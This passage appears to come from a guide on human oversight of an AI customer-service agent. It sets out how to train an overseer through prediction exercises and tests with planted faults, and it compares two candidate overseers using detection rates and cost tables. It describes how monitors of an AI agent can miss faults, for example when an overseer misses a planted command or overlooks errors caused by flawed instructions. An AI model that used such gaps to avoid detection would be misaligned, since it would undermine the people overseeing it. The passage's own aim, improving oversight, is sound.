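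Both countries' principles concern the people who validate a model, not someone who watches its individual decisions. They support having a reviewer who is independent of Ruth, but they don't settle whether Ruth or Owen should oversee the agent. The US guidance adds that good validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so an independent reviewer who only skims the logs would not be much use.

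### Preparing the overseer

Whoever gets the job needs practice on this particular agent. Here is a procedure the company could use with Owen.

1. **Predict before reading.** The company gives Owen 30 messages that the agent has already handled, including many that it handled badly. For each one, he writes down what he thinks the agent did and how sure he is, then finds out. Because the agent's behavior varies, the company runs it five times on each message and shows him all five results.
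2. **Shape a practice copy.** Owen changes the instructions on a copy that can't reach real customers. He might raise the refund limit from $50 to $100, say which of the 30 messages this will affect, and run them again. The company deletes the copy afterwards, so he has no finished product to be proud of.
3. **Read explanations of the surprises.** Owen reads about the cases he got wrong and skips the rest. If the agent's own account is that it refused a refund because the receipt was missing, he adds a receipt and checks whether it changes its decision.
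4. **Pass a test with planted faults.** Owen watches the agent through sessions as long as his real shifts, on the exact version that the company will deploy. Somebody other than Ruth or Owen chooses the faults and puts some of them late in a session. Owen knows that there may be faults, but not how many or when.
5. **Retest after each update.** A new model, a new instruction or access to a new tool all count as updates. Owen predicts the agent's behavior on 20 fresh messages, and if he does clearly worse than before, he repeats the earlier steps.

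The procedure as a whole is untested. Its steps have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Predict before reading | People who predicted a picture program's answers and saw the results became better at predicting it | That it helps to do this before reading explanations, and that it works with agents |
| Shape a practice copy | Steering a cursor made people better at monitoring it, as Kessel and Wickens found | That changing an agent's instructions has a similar benefit |
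| Read explanations of the surprises | Explanations improved people's predictions of some AIs but not others | That they help most after a wrong prediction |
| Pass a test with planted faults | Most of Anthropic's testers missed a planted command, so the company can't assume that an overseer will notice one | That people who do well on the test will do well at work |
| Retest after each update | None | That knowledge of one version can be wrong about the next |

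The second step has the least evidence to justify the time it takes. People learned about the university admissions algorithm by changing applicants' details, without altering the algorithm. Owen might learn as much by trying new messages on the agent as by rewriting its instructions, so a company with little time could have him skip the rewriting.

The test with planted faults should stay even if every other step is dropped. It is the only step that would show if Owen had learned a lot about the agent but still couldn't catch its mistakes, as seems to have happened to the people who watched the longer video about a writing assistant.

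The last step requires some cooperation from the supplier. If the company rents a model that the supplier can change without notice, nobody will know when Owen's knowledge has gone out of date. The company could ask for notice in the contract and send the model the same set of messages every week to detect unannounced changes.

### Choosing between Ruth and Owen

Suppose Ruth and Owen both complete the training and take the test. An independent reviewer has prepared 200 of the agent's actions, 40 of them faulty. In 20 of the faulty actions, the agent disobeyed its instructions, for example by refunding more than the limit. In the other 20, it followed Ruth's instructions exactly, but they led to the wrong result. For example, one customer had bought two identical tickets, and the agent refunded one as a duplicate charge.

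| | Ruth flagged | Owen flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faults where the agent disobeyed its instructions | 18 | 15 |
| 20 faults where the instructions were flawed | 6 | 17 |
| 160 correct actions | 8 | 32 |

Ruth catches 60% of the faults and flags 5% of the correct actions. Owen catches 80% and flags 20%. Ruth scores slightly better on d′, the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, with about 1.9 to his 1.7. These scores don't show the large difference in the second row. Ruth reads her own intentions into the instructions, so when the agent follows them, its action looks right to her. The difference in the first row, 18 against 15, could easily be due to chance.

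To choose between them, the company needs to know what mistakes cost. Suppose each missed fault costs an average of $200 in lost money and annoyed customers, and checking each flag takes $4 of staff time. In 1,000 real actions, the company expects 10 faults of each kind. At her test rates, Ruth would catch 9 + 3 = 12 faults and miss 8, which costs $1,600. She would also flag 5% of the 980 correct actions, or 49. Checking all 61 of her flags costs $244, for a total of $1,844. The same calculation for Owen gives 4 missed faults ($800) and 212 flags ($848), for a total of $1,648.

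The answer changes if the agent does. The table adds two possible results of an update that halves the number of faults.

| Faults in 1,000 actions | Cost with Ruth | Cost with Owen | Cost with no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 disobedient, 10 from flawed instructions | $1,844 | $1,648 | $4,000 |
| 5 disobedient, 5 from flawed instructions | $1,022 | $1,224 | $2,000 |
| None disobedient, 10 from flawed instructions | $1,610 | $1,126 | $2,000 |

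If both kinds of fault become rarer, Ruth is the better choice, because the harm from Owen's false alarms then outweighs the benefit of the extra faults he catches. If the agent only becomes more obedient, Owen's advantage grows, because the faults that remain are mostly in the instructions, and whoever wrote the instructions is least likely to see those.

All these costs assume that Ruth and Owen would do as well at work as they did on the test, where faults were at least ten times as common. With the overseer's agreement, the company can check this by continuing to plant occasional faults after the overseer starts work, and stopping each one before it reaches a customer.

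Before it appoints anyone, the company should also show Ruth the 14 faults from flawed instructions that she missed. She is best placed to rewrite those instructions, and if she adds a line about customers who buy two of the same ticket, nobody will have to catch that mistake again. The new instructions would count as an update, so she and Owen would both need another test.
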